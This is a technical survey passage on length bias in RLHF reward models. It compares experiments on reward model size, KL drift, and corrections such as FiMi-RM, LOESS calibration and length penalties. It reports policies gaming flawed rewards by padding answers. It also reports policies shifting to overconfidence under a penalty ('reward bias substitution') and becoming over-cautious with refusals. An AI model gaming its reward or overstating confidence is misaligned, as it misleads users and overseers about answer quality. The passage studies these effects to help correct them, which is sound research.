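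The target length should make the length-only policy's answers about as long as the learned-reward policy's. The answers from Singhal and colleagues' two WebGPT policies differed in length by a factor of two, which makes the policies' similar win rates hard to interpret. Matching only the average length may be too lenient, since a good reward model could lengthen answers to some prompts and not others. A stricter baseline would set each training prompt's target to the length of the learned-reward policy's answer to that prompt. Any remaining advantage of the learned reward would then be more clearly due to content. The experiment should also compare the policies at similar KL divergence from the starting policy, because the strength of optimization affects both length and quality.

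Many current models write a hidden chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and the lengths of the two should be measured separately. In the RLHF training of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open Nvidia model, total length rose quickly, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the reward model did not score. A length-only reward should therefore apply to the visible answer. Reports should give medians as well as means. In Yin and colleagues' run on chat prompts, the median Arena-Hard answer grew from 613 to 970 tokens, while the mean shrank from 1,444 to 1,062 because the trained model's answers rarely reached the length limit.

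The most important comparison is directly between the learned-reward and length-only policies. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within two points takes about 2,400 prompts, nearly five times as many as Singhal and colleagues used per dataset. Several judges should score the same answers, because the choice of judge can change a win rate by more than the effect under study. When *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) evaluated two reward models through the policies they trained, the baseline's win rate ranged from 34.4% to 44.0% across four recent judges.

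Rankings of methods may be more stable than their win rates. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a study of length control in RL, scored four methods with two judges and got the same order from both. It also used Arena-Hard-v2's built-in length correction, which estimates the effects of model and relative length together. A length-controlled score like this should accompany the raw win rate, along with a comparison of answers matched in length.

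People should judge a sample of the answers, since language-model judges may share a preference for length even after a correction. Questions with checkable answers would add a measure that verbosity can't easily inflate. If people do not prefer the learned-reward policy's answers at matched length, and it does no better on the checkable questions, the reward model has added little beyond length on those prompts. If people do prefer them, the policy has learned something beyond length from the reward model, though the model's scores may still favor length more than people would want.

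## Whether larger and stronger reward models slow the growth

The reward models that a token count could match in 2023 were small and not very accurate. A larger or better-trained reward model should recognize more of what makes an answer good. If the growth in length comes from a flaw in the scores, answers should grow less with such a model.

The evidence on whether larger or stronger reward models slow length growth is mostly indirect. Studies of reward model size tend to measure how accurately the model ranks pairs or the trained policy's benchmark scores, while studies that track length tend to use a single reward model. A reward model can also get stronger without getting larger, through better data or training.

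### Size and accuracy

In a brief check in 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters (13B) to compare with their 7B one. Accuracy at ranking pairs rose only from 80% to 81.2%, apparently on RLCD. They did not run PPO against the larger model, so the check doesn't show how the larger size would have affected response length.

The gain was small at ChatGLM too, where Hou and colleagues found a 32B reward model only marginally more accurate than a 6B one and took this as a sign that scaling has limited benefits. In *Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's open chat models, reward model accuracy generally rose with both model size and the amount of preference data, and it had not yet leveled off. But *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in two open families of conventional reward models, InternLM2 and Skywork, some 7B and 8B versions outperformed the 20B and 27B ones.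 The paper's own reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, did improve with size from 7B to 32B.

Even a reliable gain in accuracy would not show that a larger reward model has less length bias. Suppose a reward model's score is 0.005 per token plus a term for everything else it recognizes. A larger model could get much better at the second term, and so rank more pairs correctly, while still adding 0.005 per token. It could also add more. If annotators overvalue length, a reward model that predicts their choices better will have learned to overvalue it too, and this will raise its measured accuracy on held-out choices.

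A similar problem affects the best-known evidence that larger reward models hold up better under optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models of various sizes on the labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score reached a higher peak with larger proxies.

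This shows that a larger reward model can delay the point at which optimization becomes harmful, but the finding is not specific to length. If the gold model gives long answers higher scores, longer answers count as real improvements in this setup. A larger proxy that matches the gold model more closely would then reproduce the higher scores for length more accurately too.

### One policy trained against two sizes of reward model

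A better test keeps the policy fixed and changes only the reward model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, and trained reward models at 13B and 70B. At each size, they trained one on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's judgments, and another on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs that included UltraFeedback. They used each of the four reward models both to pick the best of sixteen answers from the SFT model and to train a policy with PPO.

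| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column. With UltraFeedback, the larger reward model raised the best-of-16 average by 4.2 points but the PPO average by only 0.6. Most of the PPO gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

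In the best-of-16 results, going from a 13B to a 70B UltraFeedback reward model improved reasoning much more than chat. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 67.0% on GSM8K and from 50.0% to 59.9% on the reasoning tasks of Big Bench Hard, while the win rate rose only from 91.6% to 92.6% on the original AlpacaEval and from 20.5% to 22.4% on the length-controlled version. A preference for length matters most in open-ended chat, and the two reward models may have learned much the same preference because they were trained on the same GPT-4 judgments. Their similar chat results are only a hint of this, since two reward models can achieve similar win rates by choosing answers of different lengths.

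Ivison and colleagues do not report how long the answers were, and even if they did, their PPO runs would be hard to interpret because the KL coefficient β was 0.05 with the 13B reward models and 0.0325 with the 70B ones. According to the drift formula, in which length growth equals the covariance of score and length divided by β, that change alone would increase the growth by 54%. The covariance would have to be 35% lower for the 70B model to keep the growth equal. They also left the rewards unnormalized, so any difference in the spread of scores would affect length too. Finally, they gave a large negative reward, such as −10, to any answer that reached the 1,024-token limit, which must have discouraged very long answers whatever scores the reward model gave them.

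They had good reason to lower β. In their tests, overall performance dropped sharply with the 13B reward model when β was small, while the 70B model was more robust, which fits the results on overoptimization. But a team that trusts its reward model more because of this robustness will let the policy drift further from the reference model, and a weaker preference for length can then add as many tokens as before.

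The AlpacaEval 2 win rate was highest at the smallest β, even as other scores fell. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 both labeled the preference data and judged the benchmark. When they extended training with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model from one pass over the prompts to three, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate kept rising, but GSM8K accuracy peaked at the end of the first pass and IFEval performance peaked halfway through it. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. Even with a large reward model, the policy kept moving toward GPT-4's preferences after it had stopped improving on tasks with checkable answers. Because the win rate is corrected for length, longer answers probably do not explain the whole rise, though answers may still have grown.

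Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) used a better-controlled design in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained 9B and 32B reward models on the same data, with minimal changes to the training settings, and ran PPO from the same 9B policy. They also normalized the rewards within each group of answers to a prompt, as GRPO does, which puts both reward models' scores on the same scale. According to the drift formula, length growth at a given β then depends only on the within-prompt correlation between reward and length, which a larger reward model is supposed to reduce.

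That study's main findings are about performance. The larger reward model helped, but the improvement after PPO was much smaller than best-of-*n* sampling had suggested. Longer training kept raising the reward but added little to benchmark scores. A policy that gains reward by writing longer responses would produce this pattern, but so would one that exploits any other flaw in the reward model.

In both studies, much of the larger reward model's advantage under best-of-*n* disappeared under PPO. One possible reason is that in best-of-*n* the reward model only ranks typical answers from the SFT model, whereas PPO moves the policy toward answers that are rare or absent in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models tend to make the same mistakes on such answers. If small and large reward models also share these mistakes, including too high a reward for long answers,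 a larger model would help less just as the growth in length became serious. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Policies and reward models that grow together

Other studies enlarge the policy and the reward model together. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) used Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, with four random seeds at each size, to reproduce OpenAI's experiment on summarizing Reddit posts. Larger reward models predicted the labelers' choices more accurately, and a GPT-3.5 judge preferred the larger policies' summaries to human-written ones more often.

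Because each reward model started as a copy of the SFT model of the same size, these results can't separate the effect of the reward model's size from that of the policy's size. A larger policy may write longer or shorter summaries before any RL, vary their length more or less, and find different ways to raise the reward. In their scaling study, Hou and colleagues held the reward model fixed and found that larger policies gained less from RLHF, so policy size matters on its own.

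The ChatGLM results described earlier show that such comparisons can mislead. PPO shortened the 6B policy's answers but lengthened the 32B policy's. If each policy had a reward model of its own size, the larger reward model coincided with more growth. But the larger policy or the settings of the two runs may have caused the difference.

Huang and colleagues also describe a cause of long answers that is unrelated to the reward model. A language model ends its answer with a special end-of-text token. Many developers also use this token as padding to bring all training examples to equal length. SFT normally ignores padding, so it then ignores the real end-of-text tokens too, and the model never learns to stop and often keeps writing. Huang and colleagues warn that this could worsen the growth in length that others had seen after RLHF. When they used separate tokens, their trained policies always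 learned to end their summaries. A comparison of reward model sizes would have to handle these tokens the same way in every run, or a fault in the code could look like an effect of size.

In their preference data, the median preferred summary has 32 tokens and the median rejected one 30, but the longest summaries have 169. The human-written summaries used for SFT have at most 53 tokens, so the reward models were trained on summaries more than three times as long as any the policy had learned to imitate. A policy could therefore lengthen its summaries considerably before its reward model had to score summaries longer than any in its training data, although such long summaries may have been rare in that data.

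### Combining reward models

Developers can also strengthen the reward by combining several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the scores did not prevent length inflation, but using the lowest score seems to help. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares ordinary PPO with two ensembles of four reward models that differ only in their random seed. One ensemble uses the average score minus a penalty for disagreement, and the other uses the lowest score. Answers grew almost to the maximum length the model could generate under ordinary PPO and the first ensemble, but stayed shorter under the second.

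Taking the lowest score can limit growth when the reward models differ in how much they favor length. If the four add 0.004, 0.006, 0.010 and 0.012 per token, the average adds 0.008. For a long enough answer, the lowest score comes from the model that adds only 0.004, so the pressure toward length is half as strong. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove any preference for length that all four share. It also slows growth without a larger or more accurate reward model, so a reduction in length doesn't necessarily come from measuring quality more accurately.

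### What current reward models favor

The clearest evidence on size and length bias comes from tests that involve no RL. *One Bias After Another*, the source of the earlier maths test, includes two Skywork reward models made with the same recipe, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table shows how often each scored a correct solution above an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Difference |
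|---|---|---|---|
| Older DeBERTa model | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 points |
| Skywork, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 points |
| Skywork, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 points |

The larger Skywork model was more accurate than the smaller one on both kinds of solution, but it was no closer to ignoring length. Its accuracy fell slightly more on verbose solutions than the smaller model's did. Both Skywork models were biased in the same direction, while the DeBERTa model was biased in the other, so the training recipe seems to matter more than size. Two models and one kind of problem are a small sample, and the difference of about two points between the Skywork models could be noise.

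The same Skywork models still give higher scores to longer answers on average on RewardBench 2, a public test set. This can be consistent with a penalty for verbosity, because the maths test lengthens a solution while keeping its final answer the same, whereas the correlation on RewardBench 2 compares different answers, and the longer ones may contain more information.

Suppose a reward model's score is a measure of useful content minus 0.002 for each token. A 100-token answer with content worth 1.0 scores 0.8, while a 300-token answer with content worth 2.0 scores 1.4. Padding the first answer to 300 tokens without adding content lowers its score to 0.4. The reward model therefore penalizes length itself, even though the longer of the two original answers scores higher.

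The type of question could also explain the difference, since a reward model may have learned to favour short answers in maths and detailed ones in chat. If the correlation was calculated across answers to different prompts, some of it may reflect differences between the prompts.

A penalty on padding therefore does not guarantee short answers in RL. A policy can still gain reward by adding material that raises the score by more than the penalty for its tokens. Some additions will be useful, but others, such as an unnecessary list of caveats, may only resemble the content that people preferred in the training data.

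### Growth under strong reward models

Three years of progress in reward models evidently did not end length inflation, since policies trained against recent reward models still sometimes write much longer answers. Li and colleagues found that answers doubled in length with plain GRPO. That is not far below the growth in 2023, when answers became about 2.3 times as long on WebGPT and in AlpacaFarm.

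With GR³, the changed reward described earlier, the policy's chat score rose while its answers barely grew. The reward model could therefore guide a large improvement without the extra tokens.

A more capable judge does not necessarily keep answers short either. In *RLAR* (2026), training on GPT-5's judgments made outputs 30% longer. GPT-5 can presumably tell a complete answer from a padded one better than an 8B reward model can, so more of the added length may be useful content. The percentage alone can't show whether it is.

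As noted earlier, Li and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues saw very different growth with the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Yin and colleagues also used it, and their result differs from both. Comparing such results by the strength of the reward model is therefore an unreliable way to look for a trend.

| Experiment | Starting policy | Algorithm | Change in mean length |
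|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | +100% |
| Lamparth and colleagues, no length penalty | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +6% |
| Yin and colleagues, chat prompts | Qwen3-4B-Base | PPO | −26% |

In the third experiment, the mean length fell because the base model learned to stop before the length limit, although the median length rose. Because results differ this much under one reward model, comparing studies can't isolate the effect of a better reward model.

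In these studies, a larger reward model is often more accurate, especially on reasoning, and allows more optimization before the policy gets worse. It is unclear whether it also reduces length growth, and the Skywork pair gives no sign that size alone removes a length bias. Changes in training data and method have worked better, since they can reverse the direction of the bias.

### The missing experiment

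A direct test would train one starting policy against reward models of four or five sizes, spanning at least a factor of ten. The reward models should come from the same model family and be trained on the same preference pairs. The RL runs should otherwise be identical, including the prompts, the length limit and the treatment of the end-of-text token. GRPO runs should use a fixed divisor, because dividing by answer length could amplify the differences between reward models.

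The results should show length against KL divergence, not just length at the end of training. Suppose the smaller reward model is the starting example from the discussion of drift, where lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the larger one adds the same reward per token but responds twice as strongly to qualities unrelated to length.

| | Smaller reward model | Larger reward model |
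|---|---|---|
| Reward per added token | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
| Spread of scores | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Within-prompt correlation with length | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| KL divergence at β = 0.1 (nats) | 8 | 19.6 |
| Length growth at β = 0.1 (tokens) | 144 | 144 |
| Length growth at 8 nats (tokens) | 144 | 92 |

With the same β, both policies' responses grow by 144 tokens, so the reward model's size seems to make no difference. At the same KL divergence, however, the larger reward model produces about a third less growth. It still rewards each added token as much, but it also rewards other things, so less of the policy's change goes into length. A study that reported only one of these comparisons could support either conclusion, depending on which one it reported.

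Researchers should measure the KL divergence over whole answers, because a per-token average would hide part of the drift in policies that write more. If they plot mean length against the square root of the KL divergence, the drift formula predicts a straight line for each reward model, with a slope proportional to the within-prompt correlation between reward and length. A run with a length-only reward would give the steepest line, and a run with random rewards would show any growth that comes from the algorithm.

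If larger reward models depend less on length, their lines should be flatter. If size doesn't affect that dependence, the lines should coincide. If larger models learn the annotators' own preference for length more thoroughly, their lines should be steeper. A flatter line wouldn't prove that the remaining growth is bias. To show that, people would have to compare full and trimmed versions of the policies' answers, as described earlier.

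Each size needs several reward models trained with different seeds, because even equally accurate ones can disagree, and one small and one large model could differ in length bias by chance. A second series of runs should keep the size fixed and vary the preference data, so that the effect of size can be compared with the effect of data. In Ivison and colleagues' study, switching to a mixture of datasets raised the 13B reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points, more than scaling to 70B did, but the policy trained against it got slightly worse.

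The comparison can also be made without RL. Ivison and colleagues gave each reward model the same sixteen answers to choose from, so anyone with those answers and scores could compare the average length of each model's choices. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the highest of sixteen scores lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the chosen answer is longer than average by 1.77 times the correlation between score and length times the standard deviation of length. In the example above, this is 64 tokens for the smaller reward model and 41 for the larger. Only the order of the scores matters, so their scale has no effect, and there is no β to choose.

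This would be a good first step but could not replace the RL runs. Best-of-16 moves the output distribution by at most 1.8 nats, and reward models can behave differently when the distribution moves further. In the same study, the 70B reward model trained on the mixture gave the lowest AlpacaEval 2 win rate of the four under best-of-16 (19.0%) but the highest after PPO (31.6%).

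## What happens when the length preference is removed

Removing a reward model's length bias also tests why answers grow longer during training. If the bias causes the growth, training a policy on corrected scores should stop it without reducing quality. If the optimizer adds length by itself, some growth should remain, and if the longer answers were better, quality should fall.

These predictions hold only if the correction removes the preference for length and changes nothing else. Length correlates with coverage, hedging, tone and many other features, so a correction may also remove part of a useful preference or leave the policy to exploit a different bias.

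### Corrections during reward model training

ODIN, the 2024 method that Bu and colleagues compared with their own, keeps length out of its quality score by training a separate score to track length. The two scores together predict the annotators' choices, but RL uses only the quality score.

The robust reward model (RRM), from 2024, uses a causal analysis of preference data to generate extra training pairs that make the data more balanced. Reward scores can still correlate with length after balancing, as they did in Singhal and colleagues' balanced RLCD run.

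*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* trains the reward model on the counterfactual pairs described earlier. Pairs that differ only in length train it not to reward padding, while pairs of similar length but different content train it to reward content. Of these methods, this one comes closest to changing only the length preference, provided the rewriting is precise.

In Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, a small network predicts the reward from length alone, and the reward model learns to make its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. Training switches between the two models every eight steps so that the network can adjust to changes in the reward model.

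The network can learn a curved relationship between length and reward, whereas ODIN and simple length penalties assume a linear one. In Zhao and colleagues' data, scores rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. Suppose a bias adds 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and nothing beyond. After a linear penalty of 0.005 per token, a 100-token answer would still have an unearned bonus of 0.5, while a 300-token answer would have a net deduction of 0.5. The corrected reward would therefore still favor longer answers up to 100 tokens and penalize any length beyond that.

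The curve may not be all bias, however. Scores would also flatten if each extra sentence gave the reader less information than the one before, and the method removes the whole curve in either case.

### Length and quality with the corrected reward models

Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with a standard reward model, a linear length penalty and their own runs of ODIN. They used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers and to relabel preference pairs for DPO. They avoided PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. Each cell gives the mean length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model.

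| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 148, 68.3% | 179, 62.9% | 254, 58.6% | 267, 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 144, 69.2% | 158, 62.7% | 227, 57.7% | 250, 57.8% |
| ODIN | 115, 71.4% | 168, 63.5% | 244, 58.9% | 214, 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 125, 72.6% | 123, 66.7% | 174, 62.2% | 189, 59.5% |

FiMi-RM produced shorter answers and higher win rates than the standard reward model in all four comparisons. This is the expected result if the reward model caused the length inflation, at least for the length that the correction removed. The lengths don't show how much growth remained, because measuring that would require the SFT model's length as a baseline.

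The corrected reward models also seem to judge answers better. Overall accuracy on held-out pairs hardly changed, but accuracy improved when pairs won by the longer answer and pairs won by the shorter answer counted equally. On that measure, Qwen rose from 68.8% with the standard model to 69.7% with FiMi-RM, and Gemma rose from 64.2% to 67.7%. The Gemma model in particular may have learned more from the rest of each answer because it couldn't use length as a shortcut.

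ODIN's results depend heavily on the optimization method. With Qwen, it shortened the best-of-8 selections by 33 tokens but the DPO policy's answers by only 10. In Bu and colleagues' PPO runs, it removed nearly all the growth in length. DPO probably weakens a correction because the reward model only decides which of two existing answers is labeled preferred. The correction matters only for pairs whose label it flips, and it doesn't remove DPO's own tendency to lengthen answers.

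That tendency can persist even when training penalizes length. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Park and others (2024), who added a length penalty to DPO. The outputs became shorter, but in 11 of 12 penalized settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in DPO's implicit reward, measured on the policy's own answers. The implicit reward is the reward function for which the trained policy would be optimal. With ordinary DPO, it had correlated only weakly with length on the training data.

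### Corrections to a finished reward model

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) adjusts the reward model's scores after training, using LOESS (locally weighted regression). For each answer, LOESS estimates the average score of answers of about the same length, giving the closest lengths the most weight. The method subtracts this estimate from the answer's score, leaving how far the answer scores above or below others of its length. This assumes that true quality doesn't vary with length. If longer answers really are better on average, the subtraction removes that difference too.

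*One Bias After Another* works inside the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations, which form a vector *h*. The researchers took correct maths solutions averaging 171 words and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. They averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the difference to length 1. The result, *p*, is the direction in which activations move when a solution becomes more verbose. The correction removes that component from every answer:

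$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The score is typically a weighted sum of the activations, *w* · *h*, in which case the correction lowers it by (*w* · *p*)(*p* · *h*). The first factor is how much the output layer rewards verbosity, and the second is how strongly the activations represent the answer as verbose. If the output layer penalizes verbosity, the first factor is negative and the correction raises the scores of verbose answers.

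Removing a length direction doesn't always make reward scores less correlated with length. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the older DeBERTa model, which favored verbose solutions. It rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, a newer model that penalized them. Average accuracy across five reward models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

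A single direction may not capture everything a reward model represents about length. The paper reports results for classifiers trained to distinguish verbose from concise solutions by the reward model's activations. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Removing one direction lowered the classifier's score from 0.996 to 0.509 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but only from 1.000 to 0.770 for the smallest Skywork model. The Skywork model could still base its rewards on length after that direction is removed.

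### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

A correction can seem to work or fail depending on which answers the researcher compares. In the table of invented scores below, a reward model scores two answers to each of two prompts. It gives both answers to the same prompt equal scores, but it scores answers to prompt B higher. The correction fits a straight line to all four scores and subtracts it.

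| Prompt | Length (tokens) | Original score | Value on fitted line | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| A | 200 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 300 | 3.0 | 2.4 | +0.6 |
| B | 400 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

The correction reduces the correlation between score and length across all four answers from 0.89 to exactly zero, but it creates a bias against length within each prompt, where none existed before. The longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 lower than the shorter one. RL and best-of-*n* compare only answers to the same prompt, so the new bias would affect them, although the original correlation would not have.

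Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested LOESS calibration and the removal of a length direction on five reward models. They sampled 64 answers per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, fitted both corrections on 293 AlpacaEval prompts, and used each reward model to pick the best answer to each of 512 other prompts. As noted earlier, LOESS calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates of the corrected selections against the uncorrected ones.

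| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | After LOESS | After direction removal | Win rate, LOESS | Win rate, direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
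| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After LOESS calibration, three of the four newer reward models had within-prompt correlations further from zero than before. The average size of the correlations rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, even though the bias appeared to have almost vanished in the pooled figure.

On grade-school maths problems, the error was in the opposite direction. After calibration, all five reward models had positive within-prompt correlations between length and reward, and the average size of the correlations rose from 0.076 to 0.096. This could happen if harder problems get both longer solutions and lower scores. The fitted curve would then slope downward, and subtracting it would add reward for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy at choosing a correct solution fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other four models' accuracy changed by less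 than a percentage point.

Removing the length direction did better on both sets of prompts. It helped the DeBERTa model most, raising its AlpacaEval win rate and increasing its maths accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. This is good evidence that removing a strong length bias can improve a reward model's choices. The comparison is not quite neutral, because Lamparth and Fein were also lead authors on *One Bias After Another*, and they ran the rival method at one untuned setting.

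A within-prompt correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better selections. Removing the length direction brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation to −0.011, but its win rate of 46.2% was the lowest in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the most negative correlation after LOESS calibration, yet its selections won slightly more than half the time.

FiMi-RM also penalizes a correlation across a training batch, which presumably mixes prompts, so it could have the same problem. Its best-of-8 selections did get shorter, so its preferences also changed within prompts, but the change could have been too large or too small on particular kinds of prompt.

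### A length penalty during RL

Lamparth and colleagues then tested a correction in full RL training. In the GRPO runs described earlier, whose reward model appears above as Skywork-Llama-8B, they subtracted a charge for length from each score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{len}(y)}{100}$$

With λ = 8, ten more tokens lower the reward by 0.8. The team trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three values of λ. They tested the policies' knowledge with multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be correct. Calibration error measures how far this stated confidence is from the policy's accuracy.

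| Measure | Before RL | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

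At λ = 8, the policy's stated confidence rose as its TriviaQA accuracy fell, and that confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. None of this happened without the penalty, so GRPO alone did not cause it. Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern *reward bias substitution*, in which the penalty blocks one way of raising the reward and the policy shifts to another.

A policy that can no longer gain reward through length could plausibly gain it by sounding more confident. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, and reward models tend to give lower scores to responses that contain them. In *One Bias After Another*, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. Under a length penalty, cutting hedges can therefore both shorten a policy's responses and raise their reward model scores.

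The results only partly support this explanation. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, confidence rose by 0.04 and accuracy fell by 0.15, so the drop in accuracy accounts for about four fifths of the increase in the gap between them. Removing hedges would not by itself make a trivia answer wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident answers in these runs. A steep penalty may instead have made the policy worse at answering open-ended questions. The steady MMLU score is evidence against a general loss of ability, but MMLU requires only a single-letter answer.

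Some seeds must also have lost far more accuracy than others, because the 95% interval for the drop at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, much wider than sampling error on 1,000 questions would explain.

λ = 4 is the more useful setting for studying what causes length growth, because it brought answers to 188 tokens, close to the 192 before RL, whereas λ = 8 cut them well below the starting length. At λ = 4, TriviaQA accuracy and confidence changed in the same direction as at λ = 8, but the changes were at or near the limit of statistical significance. The runs therefore show clear harm from shortening answers well below their original length, but only possible harm from canceling the growth.

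The team also expected that flattery might change. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt, so a length penalty could favor endorsement. In the GRPO runs, however, the policy did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. That test measures giving in to pressure, which may not change in the same way as endorsing what someone did.

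Miao and others (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, re-tested Singhal and colleagues' length penalty with PPO on three models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's preference for the trained policies still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals rather than length. Miao and others showed the refusals only through examples and did not measure how often policies trained without the penalty refused.

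### Why a fixed test set can't confirm a correction

The theorem of Lamparth and colleagues described at the start implies that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another trait or from an overcorrection.

The drift formula shows how the four cases in the proof work. In each case, the reward model gives equal weight to three traits, here called length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters to users. The correction removes the length term. The three traits vary independently in the test set, and only the reference model differs between the cases.

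Under the drift formula, optimization shifts a trait's mean by the trait's covariance with the reward, divided by β. Deleting the length term from the reward therefore lowers each remaining trait's mean by its covariance with length in the reference model's answers, divided by β, or raises it if that covariance is negative. The table uses β = 1.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
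|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Clean success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another trait shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias moves to another trait |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set doesn't contain these covariances, because they describe how the reference model writes. More test answers of the same kind, or extra labels on the existing ones, wouldn't help.

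In this proof, Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another irrelevant trait as a move, and in the third case confidence falls. A correction would raise confidence, as in the GRPO runs, only if the reference model's longer answers were less confident than its shorter ones. That is plausible when the extra length consists of hedges.

The theorem also requires a test set that doesn't come from the reference model. If the reference model wrote the test answers and β is known, an evaluator can weight each answer by e^(*r*/β) and estimate what the optimal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when RL favors answers that the reference model rarely writes, because the sample then contains few or none of them.

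Researchers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the optimized policies, according to a companion theorem. They train or select with the original reward and with the corrected one, then compare the average of every relevant trait and the true quality of the answers. The theorem is true almost by definition, since changes in these quantities define the four outcomes. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality and knowing which traits to include.

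Few published corrections come with such measurements. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning. In five of them, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track the other traits needed to detect a shift. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the quality of the optimized policy, and none of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

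### What stable length leaves open

Stable length doesn't show that a reward model is unbiased. The λ = 4 policies' answers stayed within four tokens of their original length, even though the same frozen reward model had lengthened answers without the penalty. A reward model might also favor long answers in chat and short ones in maths, so that the average length hardly changes. If a correction narrows the spread of scores, the policy drifts less at the same β, so its answers can stay near their original length even if some bias remains.

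The penalty runs also do not show that every correction does harm, because they used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, with a fixed penalty per token. ODIN, FiMi-RM and counterfactual pairs change what the reward model learns, so they could affect confidence differently. The GR³ runs kept length almost flat while the chat score rose, but a chat score would probably not detect a loss of calibration. Length grew only slightly at λ = 0, but the training cap of 256 tokens per answer may have limited that growth, since the average started at 192.

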